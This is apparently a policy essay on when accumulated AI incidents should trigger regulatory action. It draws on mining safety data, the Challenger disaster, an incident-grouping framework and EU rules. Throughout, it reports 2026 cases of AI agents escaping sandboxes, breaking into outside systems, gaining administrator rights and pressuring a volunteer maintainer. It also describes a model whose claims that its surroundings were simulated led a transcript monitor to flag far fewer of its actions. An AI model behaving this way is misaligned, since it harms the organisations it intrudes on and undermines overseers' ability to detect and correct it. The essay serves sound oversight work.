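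In this story the disruptions make one another worse, which is a stronger condition than adding up. The blackout does so much damage because the markets and public trust have already weakened. Kasirzadeh compares the process to greenhouse gases, but each tonne of carbon dioxide contributes to warming without interacting with other tonnes. An official could test whether her account applies to a set of AI incidents by asking whether later incidents do more damage because of the earlier ones.

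Most unrelated incidents do not make each other more harmful. A chatbot that leaks a customer list in Ohio, for example, does not make a wrong dose in a French hospital more dangerous. But some incidents that look unrelated strain the same person or resource. AISI's test agents pressured a volunteer who maintains a piece of open-source software, and he refused them. If agents from several companies had pressured him every week, he might eventually have given in or quit, and many businesses depend on volunteers like him.

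Kasirzadeh considers the objection that such effects are too complex to track. She replies that the complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, with bodies in each sector sharing data much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system. That is a fair answer to the objection, but it does not supply a threshold for action, which she leaves outside the paper's scope. A thought experiment about 2040 can justify watching for interactions between incidents, but not acting after a particular number of them, such as five.

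### The self-torturer

Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) introduced the standard example of a series in which each step is acceptable but the whole is not. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes it, a man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting in return for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next, so every week he prefers to take the money. At setting 1,000 he would have $10 million but be in excruciating pain, and he would much rather be at 0 with nothing.

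His preferences are circular, though no single step is the mistake: he prefers 1 over 0, 2 over 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 over 1,000. The philosophers Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman attribute the problem to his vague goal of avoiding extreme pain, which no one step defeats. Quinn's own solution was for the man to choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and keep to it, even though one more step will still look worth taking when he gets there.

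A regulator who judges every incident alone is in a similar position. Letting the latest one pass avoids an inquiry and a quarrel with a large company, and the harm it adds is too small to notice. Gradual encroachment by a rival state, where no single move is worth fighting over, is an even closer match. The comparison fails for unrelated incidents because the self-torturer feels all of the current himself, whereas ten victims in ten cities are each only at setting 1. Unlike the self-torturer, a government can also usually turn the dial back, for instance by tightening a rule next year. Quinn's advice to set the limit before the series begins is still useful to a regulator who suspects that she will always find a reason to let the next incident pass.

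The total-harm argument is strong for Grok, uncertain for ChatGPT and weak for the agent break-ins of 2026. The known harm from the break-ins includes some stolen credentials and private data, deleted records and a few interrupted services, spread over roughly a dozen organisations. One bad ransomware attack can easily do more damage. A large total of unrelated harms also tends to call for ordinary regulation rather than an alarm. Road accidents kill many people every year, and governments respond with speed limits and crash standards rather than emergency meetings. Anyone who thinks the break-ins should have set off a cumulative trigger must rely mainly on their value as an early warning.

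### Whether minor accidents foretell major ones

People in industrial safety have argued about this for ninety years. In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, concluded that for every accident causing a major injury, there are 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Safety managers drew this ratio as a triangle and put it on posters. Heinrich derived it from insurance records of about 50,000 incidents. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) explains that those records are no longer available and that his categories were too loose for anyone to repeat the exercise. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020) adds that it is unclear whether the data came from a single business or a whole industry.

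Minor injuries help forecast deaths only if workplaces that have more of them than similar workplaces are also more likely to have a death later. The ratio of minor injuries to deaths is not a warning by itself, because most workplaces have more minor injuries than deaths.

Yorio and Moore tested this on 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012. They recorded how many incidents of each type a mine reported in one year and whether anyone died there the next year, which happened in 668 cases. The results below are odds ratios, so a value of 1.10 means that each additional incident is associated with 10 per cent higher odds of a death the following year.

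| Incident in the previous year | Considered alone | Allowing for hours worked and the other incident types |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury causing lost or restricted working days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Lesser reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

On its own, every type of incident seems to predict deaths, mostly because a mine with 500 workers has more sprained wrists and more deaths than a mine with five. After the analysis adjusts for hours worked and the other incident types, disabling injuries still predict deaths, and events that injured nobody do so slightly, but ordinary injuries do not. Events that injured nobody have some predictive value because the ones American mines report, such as roof falls, gas explosions and hoisting equipment failures, could easily have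 killed someone.

Severity also predicted deaths better than a plain count of injuries did. After adjusting for hours worked, the odds of a death in the next year at mines that lost more than 100 working days to injury in a year were 2.7 times those at mines that lost none. Mines that lost 16 days or fewer did not differ detectably from mines that lost none.

A second study, *Lagging or leading* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020), used the same federal database for 2006 to 2017, so it is not a fully independent check. Across 24,910 mines, each additional near miss was associated with 3 per cent higher odds of a death the following year, after allowing for hours worked. Ten extra near misses would therefore correspond to odds about a third higher. Deaths were rare, however. The paper's averages imply a fatal event in roughly one mine in 400 each year, and ten extra near misses would bring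 a mine at average risk to about one in 300. An inspector who closed every such mine would be wrong nearly every time, but the same signal could justify sending someone to check the roof supports.

The two studies disagree about injuries. In the later one, a higher number of ordinary injuries was associated with slightly higher odds of a death the next year, while disabling injuries had no statistically significant effect. The results may differ partly because the later study did not adjust for the other incident types. Disabling injuries were also rare, which makes their effect hard to measure.

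The other half of the theory, that minor and major accidents have the same causes, has less support. In American construction, the rate of non-fatal injuries fell sharply between 2010 and 2021 while the rate of deaths stayed flat, which would be impossible if the ratio between them were fixed. In *The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same*, the study that reports this trend, safety experts also judged whether each of seven suspected factors was present in individual cases, without being told how badly anyone had been hurt. Two of the seven factors distinguished serious injuries from minor ones, while human factors did not. The two were a missing direct control (a safeguard that works even if someone makes a mistake) and a work plan that was missing or ignored.

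The same study found no difference in causes between serious injuries and potentially serious near misses. This supports learning from near misses, but the result follows partly from the study's definitions. The researchers counted a near miss as potentially serious only if it involved a large amount of energy and no direct control, so a missing control was almost certain to appear among the causes. By contrast, a Dutch study by Linda Bellamy found that fatal and serious non-fatal accidents involving the same hazard share causes, but in different proportions. Ventilation had failed in 36 per cent of fatal explosions and 13 per cent of non-fatal ones.

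Together, these studies support a narrower version of Heinrich's idea. A small share of minor incidents could easily have been disasters, and those are the ones to learn from. Krause (2010) estimates in *New Findings on Serious Injury and Fatality Prevention* that about 80 per cent of non-serious injuries had little potential to be serious. The estimate comes from a safety consultancy that sells its own method, but Yorio and Moore's findings on ordinary injuries point in the same direction. Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues warn that frequent, trivial events dominate overall injury rates and hide what matters.

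The count of tens of thousands of AI episodes has the same defect. An agent that tries a forbidden command in a sealed sandbox and gets an error message is closer to a sprained wrist than to a roof fall. An agent that obtains administrator rights over a service connected to the outside world is comparable to a roof fall, even if it does nothing with those rights. Nobody has yet done for AI what Yorio and his co-authors did for mines, so the claim that minor AI incidents predict major ones rests on analogy and a handful of cases. The best of these cases is OpenAI's weeks of warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion, and people picked out those warnings after the fact.

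### How people come to accept a warning

A warning doesn't help an organisation that has grown used to it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the classic account of this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), about the American space shuttle that broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber rings were supposed to seal.

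Engineers first found damage to a ring after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. They had not expected any, because the design did not allow for it. They analysed the damage, concluded that the ring still had a margin of safety, and flew again. When later flights came back with damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*. On her account, each decision was defensible given the one before, and the signals that seem clear now looked weak or mixed at the time. Nobody was reckless or secretly broke the rules, in her view.

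Vaughan's account should trouble advocates of cumulative triggers a little, because NASA was already keeping count. Its engineers recorded the damage and discussed it in formal reviews before later launches, but the level of damage at which they would stop shifted. A limit fixed in advance, as Quinn recommended to his self-torturer, guards against this drift, provided that the people under pressure to launch cannot revise it. This is a reason to have someone outside the AI company control the limit.

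The Challenger case also shows the danger of looking only at failures. On the eve of the launch, engineers worried that cold would stiffen the rings, but flights with damaged joints had taken place in both cool and warm weather, so temperature did not seem to matter much. When the presidential commission that investigated the disaster added the flights without damage, all of which had taken off at 66 degrees Fahrenheit (19 degrees Celsius) or above, the risk from cold became obvious. People usually ask for uneventful cases to show that a scare is exaggerated, but here those cases would have shown that it was justified.

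Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley looked for the same habit of mind in experiments, in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Participants read about the manager of an unmanned space mission, whose decisions were the same in every version but whose mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. They rated the lucky manager much more like the successful one than like the one who failed. In another experiment, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on when bad weather threatened. Those who had learned of earlier near misses took the risk more often, apparently because they counted the near misses as successes.

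A 2012 follow-up with Matthew Cronin found that people's reactions depended on how a near miss was described. They relaxed when it looked like a disaster that did not happen, but took more precautions when it looked like a disaster that almost happened. These were laboratory exercises, and a regulator with a staff and a legal duty may behave better than a student answering a questionnaire. Still, the result suggests that it would help, and take little effort, for incident reports to state what stopped the event. AISI did this when it wrote that several of its agents' actions would have succeeded if a person had not been alert. It could have written "No real-world harm occurred", which was also true, but most readers would have been much less concerned.

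### The case against seeing a trend

One argument against adding these incidents together is that many have little to do with one another. Leaked ChatGPT images, a shutdown at a service for programmers and a model let loose by a contractor's configuration mistake are all "AI incidents", just as a burst tyre and a drunk driver can both cause car accidents. Adding them together gives a larger number but no evidence that anything is getting worse. Unrelated events also cluster by chance, so an occasional month with six break-ins after two months with none is to be expected, even if it looks alarming.

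Attention makes the problem worse. Critics of the press coverage compare it with reporting on plane crashes, which leaves out the safe landings. After one AI company has a dramatic failure, reporters look for the next, and they treat an event that would have received only a paragraph a few months earlier as the latest in a series. Companies also look harder for incidents. In the mining data, Yorio and colleagues found that mines reported 67 per cent more near misses in the year after a death, but no statistically significant increase in injuries, probably because frightened managers began recording near misses they used to ignore. Similarly, Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure, which added to July's cluster of incidents.

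Many caught failures can also be a sign of good monitoring. OpenAI's monitors flagged an escape quickly on 20 September, for example, which is evidence that they work. A company with no near misses on record may be careful, or it may not be looking for them, and a trigger based on raw numbers would punish companies that look. This is probably the most serious objection to such a trigger. An injured worker in a mine or factory is hard to overlook, but a break-in by an AI agent can go unnoticed for months.

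Defenders of counting can accept much of this but reply that nobody knows whether incidents are unrelated until someone compares them, and that the companies are badly placed to do so because each sees only its own. Anthropic's break-ins and the one reported at Meta both began with a badly configured test. To either company this was a one-off blunder, but an official with both reports might see a weakness in how the whole industry sets up its tests. If crossing the threshold only triggers that comparison, the possibility that the incidents are unrelated is a reason to make it.

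Attention can increase the number of reported incidents, but in recognizable ways. When people search harder, they find old incidents as well as new ones, and they add more trivial cases than serious ones. If the incidents occurred recently and are becoming more severe as well as more numerous, more searching is a poor explanation. Statistical tests can help separate a real rise from better reporting. Heavy coverage also does not show that the underlying events are harmless. Newspapers exaggerate the danger of flying, but investigators still examine every crash in detail, which is one reason flying is so safe.

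The meaning of a caught failure depends on what caught it. A safeguard that stops an agent where its designers intended has worked. If the agent gets through three safeguards and is stopped only because a volunteer happens to be suspicious, all three have failed, and the outcome was closer to luck. Counting both cases as "caught" repeats the mistake that Dillon and Tinsley's participants made about the manager.

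### Which repetitions carry information

Repeated incidents are evidence of danger if they are much more likely when something is wrong than when nothing is. The same two incidents can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how many tests were run. In an invented example, an official thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a company's sandbox design is faulty. A sound design lets an agent out once in 100 tests, and a faulty one once in 10. If agents get out in both of the first two tests, the chance that the design is faulty rises to about 84 per cent. If they get out twice in fifty tests, it stays at about 5 per cent, because the 48 uneventful tests offset the evidence from the two escapes.

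Repeated failure of the *same safeguard* is therefore among the most informative patterns, because each failure is evidence about that safeguard and a company can usually say how often it has tested it. Officials need rules for deciding when two failures share a cause, but the failures can involve different victims, models or even companies.

*Rising severity* is also informative, even in a short series. In the weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents went from stray messages to administrator rights over an internal service. The agents were gaining access, which made a worse event easier, whereas unrelated glitches could fall in that order by chance. The evidence from mining is mixed. Yorio and Moore found that disabling injuries and long absences predicted deaths when counts of ordinary injuries did not, but the later study did not confirm this for disabling injuries. Severity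 should include the harm an incident could have caused. Otherwise an official would rank the agents' administrator rights, which did no damage at first, below a short outage.

*Recurrence after a fix* may be the strongest signal of the three, and one case can be enough. If a fault recurs after engineers repair it, either the repair failed or they misunderstood the problem, so their assurances about the next repair deserve less trust. After the outage in early July, OpenAI's security team fixed the vulnerability it knew about, but within about a week agents were inside Hugging Face. Containment failed again in September, although OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, compared with about eight days in July. An official who kept a single tally for containment and detection would have missed that improvement.

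Other repetitions deserve little weight. Blocked attempts inside a sandbox that holds provide some evidence about the model's tendencies, which its developer should study, but little about the danger to outsiders. Several news reports of the same break-in should count as one incident. Old incidents found in a new search correct the historical record but do not show that this month is worse than the last. If two incidents have only the involvement of AI in common, adding them together may still measure harm, as it did for Grok, but it gives no reason to expect a third.

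## Deciding which incidents belong together

Repeated failures of one safeguard are good evidence of danger, but someone first has to decide that it was the same safeguard each time. Officials decide where one incident ends and the next begins, and then which incidents form a cluster. Either decision can push the total over a threshold or keep it under, without any change in what the AI systems did.

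### One incident or a thousand

Suppose a single fault in an update causes a tax chatbot to give a thousand people the same wrong advice, and they all lose money. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, would record one incident and list notable individual cases as *variants*, which have the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as an incident already on file. Another rule might count a thousand minor incidents. Gomez and colleagues point out that the choice of counting rule can decide whether the events cross a severity threshold.

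A cumulative trigger needs to count faults and victims separately. A faulty chatbot update that harmed a thousand people would be one incident, with a severity score that reflected the number of people harmed. An official who counted it as a thousand incidents, and also gave each one a high severity score because the fault was widespread, would be counting the victims twice.

Sidhu and colleagues treat a failure that recurs as a separate problem from one that spreads. If the company repairs the chatbot in March and the same bad advice returns in May, the database's rule would probably make the May episode another variant, and the count would stay at one. That suits an archive of the ways AI can fail, but in a trigger it would hide the failed repair, so a fault that returns after the developer has declared it fixed should count as a new incident. This would favour a company that never attempts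 a repair, unless an unrepaired fault also counts again after a set time, such as a month.

One long incident can also look like several, because the OECD's monitor collects news articles about an event for four days after first registering it, and later articles are likely to end up under a separate event. EU law has no common unit for counting incidents either. The European Commission (2025) notes in its draft guidelines on serious AI incidents that the term "incident" appears in several European frameworks, each tailored to its own sector.

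### Eight questions and three outcomes

The framework that Gomez and her co-authors published in April 2026 contains a worked-out method for grouping AI incidents. Its purpose is to identify incidents that need an international response, so its threshold is higher than a national regulator's would be. An official goes through eight criteria in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident? Doubtful cases stay in while someone investigates.
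2. Is the AI system within the framework's scope?
3. Is this one of three types of incident that call for escalation before anyone has confirmed harm? The types are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the uncontained theft of a dangerous model's weights, and a developer's loss of the confirmed ability to correct or shut down a system.
4. Is the incident part of a broader pattern?
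5. Has it caused a recognised kind of harm, and does that harm reach level 4 on a five-level scale?
6. Does its spread across borders require international coordination?
7. Has it done permanent damage with consequences for other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that would have reached level 4, and could other developers' systems have the same weakness?

If an incident meets criterion 3, 5, 6 or 7, the outcome is *escalate*, and governments mobilise an international response. If it meets criterion 8, the outcome is *alert*, and they share information or offer help. The outcome for all other incidents is *discard*, although a national regulator may still pursue them. Criterion 4 only determines whether the official applies the later criteria to one incident or to a cluster.

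Not every 2026 case would need to be part of a cluster to escalate. During the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI could presumably have stopped its agents at any time, but for about a week it did not know there was anything to stop. The wording of criterion 3 leaves open whether that counts as losing the confirmed ability to intervene. If it does, the intrusion would escalate under that criterion alone.

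### Root causes and time windows

Under criterion 4, the official checks whether the incident shares a *root cause* (an underlying fault or condition) with any earlier incident or near miss. One match is enough to form a cluster. The official checks each of the three kinds of root cause separately.

| Root cause | What the incidents have in common | Window | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | A model, dataset, software interface or other component | About 30 days | Two banks' chatbots fail because both run on the same faulty model |
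| Contextual | A way of using AI, a product design or a group of users | About 60 days | Companion chatbots from three companies make teenagers dependent on them |
| Capability | A behaviour that arises independently in different models | About 90 days | Rival models all encourage users' delusions |

The windows differ because Gomez and colleagues expect a shared component to cause failures in quick succession, while a behaviour common to several companies' models becomes apparent only as reports accumulate from each company.

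That reasoning fits a bad update that breaks many products at once, but it fits a failed repair poorly. The Hugging Face intrusion ended on 13 July, and another OpenAI agent got out of its sandbox 69 days later, on 20 September. If both escapes involved the same weak component, the link would be technical, and the 30-day window would have closed in August. Technical links would have the shortest window even though they are the most specific kind. There is a good case for setting no time limit when the developer claims to have repaired the fault.

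After finding a match, the official treats the cluster as one composite incident and scores its combined harm under criterion 5. If three break-ins each expose the records of 2,000 people, the cluster has exposed 6,000 people's records. The official scores each category of harm, such as privacy or financial loss, separately. The cluster passes if any category reaches level 4, but not if several reach only level 3.

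An incident that matches others in more than one way joins several clusters, and the most severe cluster decides the outcome. This avoids adding the same incident twice to one total. However, it favours broad clusters, because adding incidents never lowers a cluster's combined harm. A cluster that contains another will therefore always score at least as high. The capability category is the easiest to stretch and also has the longest window.

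### The test on ten incidents

The framework was tested by applying its criteria to ten cases, nearly all from the AI Incident Database. For each case, the test recorded the step at which it would have escalated and what evidence was available at the time. Details of the cases were then changed to see whether the outcome changed, for example by supposing that criminals had exploited a security flaw before researchers reported it.

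Five cases were escalated, two led to alerts, and three were discarded. One of the five, a state-linked espionage campaign that used Claude, was severe enough to escalate by itself. The other four escalated under criterion 4: the Grok images, psychological harm to chatbot users, an influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence, and the *Pravda* network, a set of websites that spread Kremlin-aligned falsehoods for AI models to absorb in training. A single Grok image or troubling conversation would almost certainly have been discarded.

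This is weaker evidence for clustering than it looks, because most of the grouping had happened before the test began. The database already had a single entry each for the Grok images, the psychological harm and Pravda. Only the influence campaign required joining separate entries, and Pravda was one of the four joined. So the test contains one real example of the task criterion 4 is meant for.

In that example, French government analysts, journalists and media auditors had already linked the four entries, but only months or years after some of the events. An official applying the rule at the time could easily have seen four unrelated events. Gomez and colleagues concede that their windows can expire before evidence of a link arrives, and that the framework cannot reopen them. They also concede that their root causes describe AI systems and leave out a common adversary, although their summary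 lists one under contextual causes.

The paper's inconsistent scoring of the Grok images also leaves it unclear which step led to their escalation. One passage credits the severity criterion, while another says that both the Grok case and the psychological harm case were escalated because the harm crossed borders, not because of its severity. Yet the appendix rates the psychological harm at level 4, which should have been enough by itself to escalate it. The paper is also inconsistent about scope. Criterion 2 excludes no field of use, but the case of Israel's military targeting systems was discarded because they were military, even though, according to the paper, it would have been the most severe of the ten.

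The authors chose the ten cases and scored them by their own judgement. Other scorers might well have disagreed, since people and a language model gave different severity ratings in 20 per cent of cases in a separate project that the paper cites. A bigger gap is that nearly all the cases were notable, so the test can reveal serious incidents that the framework misses but reveals little about false alarms. Testing for those would mean running a few hundred trivial incidents through criterion 4 and counting how many it joined together.

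### Two European rules that already do this

Two EU rules already add minor incidents together. Article 8(2) of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) covers computer failures and cyberattacks at financial firms. Article 4 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) applies to cloud companies, data centres, search engines, social networks and several other digital services.

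Secondary accounts differ on whether incidents need both a common root cause and a date within six months of each other, or only one of these. Gomez and colleagues give both versions, "and" in their main text and "or" in their appendix. The legal texts settle it: both are necessary, and so is a third condition. The network-security article, which Springlex's *Article 4 Recurring incidents* (2024) reproduces, treats minor incidents as one significant incident only if they

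- have occurred at least twice within six months,
- have the same apparent root cause, and
- together reach a set level of harm.

The finance article has the same structure. If it used "or", a bank would have to combine a failed card payment system in January with an unrelated data leak in May, and large banks would be reporting clusters all the time.

| | Finance rule | Network-security rule | Gomez framework |
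|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum number | Two | Two | Two |
| Link | Same apparent root cause | Same apparent root cause | Technical, contextual or capability |
| Window | Six months | Six months | About 30, 60 or 90 days |
| Combined level | The test for one major incident | Direct financial loss above €500,000 or 5% of yearly turnover, whichever is lower | Level 4 in one category of harm, or a later criterion |
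| Whose incidents | One firm's | One firm's | Any developer's |

Suppose a large cloud company has three outages in five months, each costing it €200,000, and traces all three to the same faulty power controller. No single outage reaches the €500,000 threshold, but together they cost €600,000, so the company must treat them as one significant incident. If the third outage has a different cause, only the first two count together, and the company does not have to report their €400,000 total on this ground.

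Several details of these rules would suit AI. The word "apparent" lets a firm group incidents before it has finished investigating them. Advisera's *Commission Implementing Regulation that supports NIS 2 directive* reproduces the loss test, which includes losses that an incident was "capable of causing", so some near misses could count. Financial firms must look for recurring incidents every month, and under a 2025 regulation they report them in aggregated form, according to Springlex's *Article 3 Recurring ICT-related incidents* (2025). Two incidents can reasonably be enough to cross the threshold, since crossing it leads only to a report.

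But the network-security rule combines incidents based only on financial loss, so break-ins that expose private messages but cost little would never add up, however many there were.

Both rules also place the duty on the firm that suffers the incidents. Anthropic's first three break-ins hit three different companies, so no victim had a second incident to combine with its first. A version for AI would have to place the duty on the developer whose agents did the damage, and it would still miss patterns that span several developers.

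### Grouping the events of 2026 in four ways

Which incidents belong together depends heavily on the link used to group them. Ten of the year's events, for example, all came to light in connection with testing or training: the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's September escape, Anthropic's first three break-ins, AISI's test, the case reported at Meta and the three reported at Google.

| Grouped by | Clusters of two or more | Events left alone or unclear |
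|---|---|---|
| Company that built the model | Anthropic 4, OpenAI 3, Google 3 (AISI's case counts for both Anthropic and OpenAI) | 1 |
| Outside testing partner | Anthropic's partner 3, Google's partner 3 | 4 |
| Failed safeguard | Badly configured test 4, isolation that agents got past 2 | 4 |
| Model behaviour | Going beyond permitted limits to complete a task 10 | 0 |

With a threshold of five, only the grouping by behaviour would set off the trigger. With a threshold of four, the groupings by company and by safeguard would too. Small facts could also change the result. It is unclear which safeguard failed in Google's three cases. If the failure was another badly configured test, the largest safeguard cluster would grow from four events to seven. If Google's testing partner is also Anthropic's, the two partner clusters would merge into one of six.

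Who could act also depends on how the incidents are grouped. A company cluster is a matter for that company's managers, while a partner cluster calls for warning the testing laboratory's other clients. The safeguard clusters suggest a need for an industry standard for isolating tests. A behaviour cluster raises questions about how companies train their models, which would take longest to answer.

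None of the four fits the weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion very well. The stray messages, the administrator rights and the outage may have had different technical causes, but each step gave the agents more access. People who defend computer networks often use MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods, to recognise minor observations as steps in a single attack. A rule for AI agents should probably treat events as a cluster if they led to one another or if they had a common cause.

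### When a shared cause joins everything

"Going beyond permitted limits to complete a task" describes all ten events, but it would also describe many of the tens of thousands of episodes that the companies are investigating. The capability category in the Gomez framework is also too broad. Language models from every company sometimes state false things with confidence. If that counts as a common behaviour, almost every harmful chatbot error belongs to one cluster, which never closes because new errors arrive well within 90 days of the last. One open problem that Sidhu and colleagues list is that categories that cover everything without overlapping may be too coarse to be informative.

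One possible test is whether a single realistic repair would have prevented every incident in a cluster. Anthropic's first three break-ins pass, because closing the open internet connection would have stopped them all. A chatbot's wrong advice about a dose and an agent's break-in would fail the test, even if someone describes both as "unreliable AI". Engineers may not know what would have worked, and a determined advocate could propose "better training" as the repair for anything, but whoever draws up the cluster would still have to name something specific.

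The argument for broad clusters, however, is that narrow ones would miss behaviour shared across companies. If models from four companies independently develop the same tendency to push past limits, that is more worrying than one laboratory's configuration mistake. The case for linking incidents by behaviour is strongest when they happened under different safeguards, because then the safeguards cannot be the whole explanation. Broad clusters are a reasonable basis for asking companies to compare their findings, but an order against one company should rest on a narrower cluster, since that company can hardly be held responsible for what its competitors' models did.

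Companies will often be the first to name an incident's cause, and they have an interest in which cause is named. Anthropic grouped its break-ins with other badly configured tests in July, then with other cases of reckless behaviour by models in September. That change went against its own interest, but a regulator cannot rely on every company to do the same. A company that wants to stay below a threshold could give each incident a different narrow cause, all of them technically accurate. The body that runs the trigger should therefore be able to see the evidence and regroup the incidents itself.

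### Who can see a pattern across companies

According to Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, each developer sees only its own incidents, so finding patterns across companies requires common definitions, compatible records and agreements to exchange data. Companies would not have to hand over complete logs. Gomez and colleagues suggest that developers could begin by sharing incident categories and frequency trends through a body such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. This would show that three companies had misconfigured tests in the same month, but probably not whether the misconfigurations were the same.

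Public databases cover many companies but lack the detail needed to group incidents. The developer is unknown in more than a third of recent incidents, so nobody can check whether they came from the same model. Even when the developer is known, the record rarely specifies the model version. Drug regulators can trace a bad reaction to a particular batch of a pill, but the paper likens the equivalent AI record to knowing little more than that a medicine caused harm.

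Outside testing laboratories are unusually well placed to connect incidents, because some of them test models from several developers. AISI saw agents built on Anthropic's models and agents built on OpenAI's models misbehave in a single set of runs. But a commercial laboratory may owe its clients confidentiality, and if its own mistake is the common cause, it has a reason to keep quiet. A regulator that receives reports from every developer would have neither problem, but the reports would need to include minor incidents.

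Even a regulator with every developer's logs would miss some patterns. In the Russian influence campaign, three of the four incidents left no meaningful signal in any developer's systems. Victims and bystanders also notice things that monitoring misses. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3 per cent of incidents before any automated monitor did. Whoever groups the incidents will therefore need a way to hear from outsiders, including open-source maintainers, hospital staff and intelligence agencies, who may know the detail that connects two cases.

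## Setting the threshold with counts, scores and rates

After officials decide which incidents belong together, they must decide how many are too many. They can set a fixed number, weight each incident by its severity, divide the count by the amount of use, or compare the count with the number they would normally expect. Each method misses something, and simple arithmetic shows how much.

### A fixed count

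A fixed count is the easiest threshold to write into law. For example, a regulator might review any company whose agents break into nine or more outside systems in a quarter. Companies can follow such a rule without statistical expertise. But the number of incidents varies from quarter to quarter even when the underlying risk hasn't changed, so a company may reach the threshold by chance.

The *Poisson distribution* describes this kind of luck. If incidents happen independently of one another, at a steady average of λ per quarter, the chance of exactly n incidents in a quarter is

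P(n) = e^(−λ) × λ^n / n!

An invented company has a baseline of 4 incidents a quarter. The formula gives a 1.3 per cent chance of exactly nine incidents in a quarter, and adding the chances of ten, eleven and so on brings the chance of nine or more to about 2.1 per cent. A threshold of nine would therefore cause a false alarm about once every twelve years. If the company's agents then became twice as dangerous and the average rose to 8, the chance of reaching nine in any one quarter would be about 41 per cent, so the regulator would need about two and a half quarters on average to notice the change.

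If a regulator watches 20 such companies and their incidents are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a quarter is 1 − 0.9786^20, or about 35 per cent. A higher threshold would prevent most of these alarms, but it would also miss most of the real increases.

| Alarm at | False alarm, one company | At least one false alarm, 20 companies | Doubled rate caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 11% | 90% | 69% |
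| 9 or more | 2.1% | 35% | 41% |
| 12 or more | 0.1% | 2% | 11% |

(All figures are for a single quarter.)

AI incidents often happen together, so the assumption that they are independent is weak. In Anthropic's July review, four of the six runs that broke into real systems had attacked the same organisation in the same exercise. If the invented company's incidents always came in pairs, with two pairs a quarter on average, the average would still be 4, but the chance of nine or more would rise from about 2 per cent to about 5 per cent. Counting incidents with the same cause as one event removes much of this problem.

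A fixed threshold also goes out of date. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) reports that the OECD's monitor recorded about 20 AI incidents and hazards a month in 2018, more than 500 a month by late 2023, and a peak of 844 in early 2024. A threshold of 50 a month would have looked cautious in 2018 but been useless by late 2023. AI may have become more dangerous, people may have used it more, or journalists may have written about it more, and a count cannot distinguish between these causes.

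### What fuller reporting does to a count

Suppose the invented company's 4 incidents a quarter are half the real number because nobody notices the rest. If the company improves its monitoring and finds them all, the count doubles to 8. The regulator then has a 41 per cent chance of an alarm each quarter, as if the danger had doubled, although the agents' behaviour hasn't changed. The opposite error, which is worse, happens when the danger doubles while the share of incidents noticed falls by half. The count then stays at 4 and the regulator sees no change.

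Changes in detection can be much larger than this. In September, Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, which uses a Claude model to review transcripts afterwards, would have caught the Mythos 5 break-in. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated that claim as true. When staff removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. A company that made this change could report many more suspicious actions the following quarter even if its models behaved exactly as before.

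Self-driving cars are a rare case in which public incident counts can be compared with better data. California requires companies that test them to report collisions within ten days and mileage every year, and penalizes those that don't. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these collision reports with entries in the AI Incident Database, which come mostly from the media. The monthly correlation between the two series was only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting did not produce a statistically significant correlation either. The database also showed no sign of the changes in collisions in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023.

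Some of this mismatch was unavoidable. The database had at most four such incidents in any month, and its entries seem to have included a few from outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision. Even so, a trigger based on these entries would have depended mainly on which incidents reporters found interesting.

### Severity-weighted scores

A plain count gives a failed login the same weight as a stolen customer list. The obvious remedy is to give worse incidents more points. The mining data gives some support for this, since Yorio and Moore found that severity predicted later deaths better than a count of injuries did.

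An official might give one point to a near miss, three to an intrusion and ten to an intrusion in which an agent takes private data, and set an alarm at 20 points. Two data thefts would set it off, and so would 20 near misses. If a data theft were worth five points, it would take four of them. No experiment can establish whether five or ten is right, because the number depends on how much worse people think a data theft is than a near miss.

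Scores are also noisier than counts. If one in ten of the invented company's incidents is worth ten points and the rest are worth one, its score averages 7.6 a quarter, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 6.6. Its count averages 4, with a standard deviation of 2. Much of the score depends on whether a serious incident happened that quarter, so a trigger with steep weights starts to work like the single-event threshold it was supposed to supplement.

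Cebrian and colleagues score reports with the formula p = log(1 + a × d), where *a*, from 0 to 1, measures how easily people could encounter or exploit a risk, and *d* is the damage it could do. The logarithm prevents a few enormous values from dominating the list. This suits their purpose of deciding which report an overworked supervisor should read next, but it would badly distort a trigger that added the scores together. If *a* is 1, two reports with a damage of 99 score 4.6 each and total 9.2, the same as one report with a damage of 9,999. A trigger that uses a total should add up the damage before taking the logarithm.

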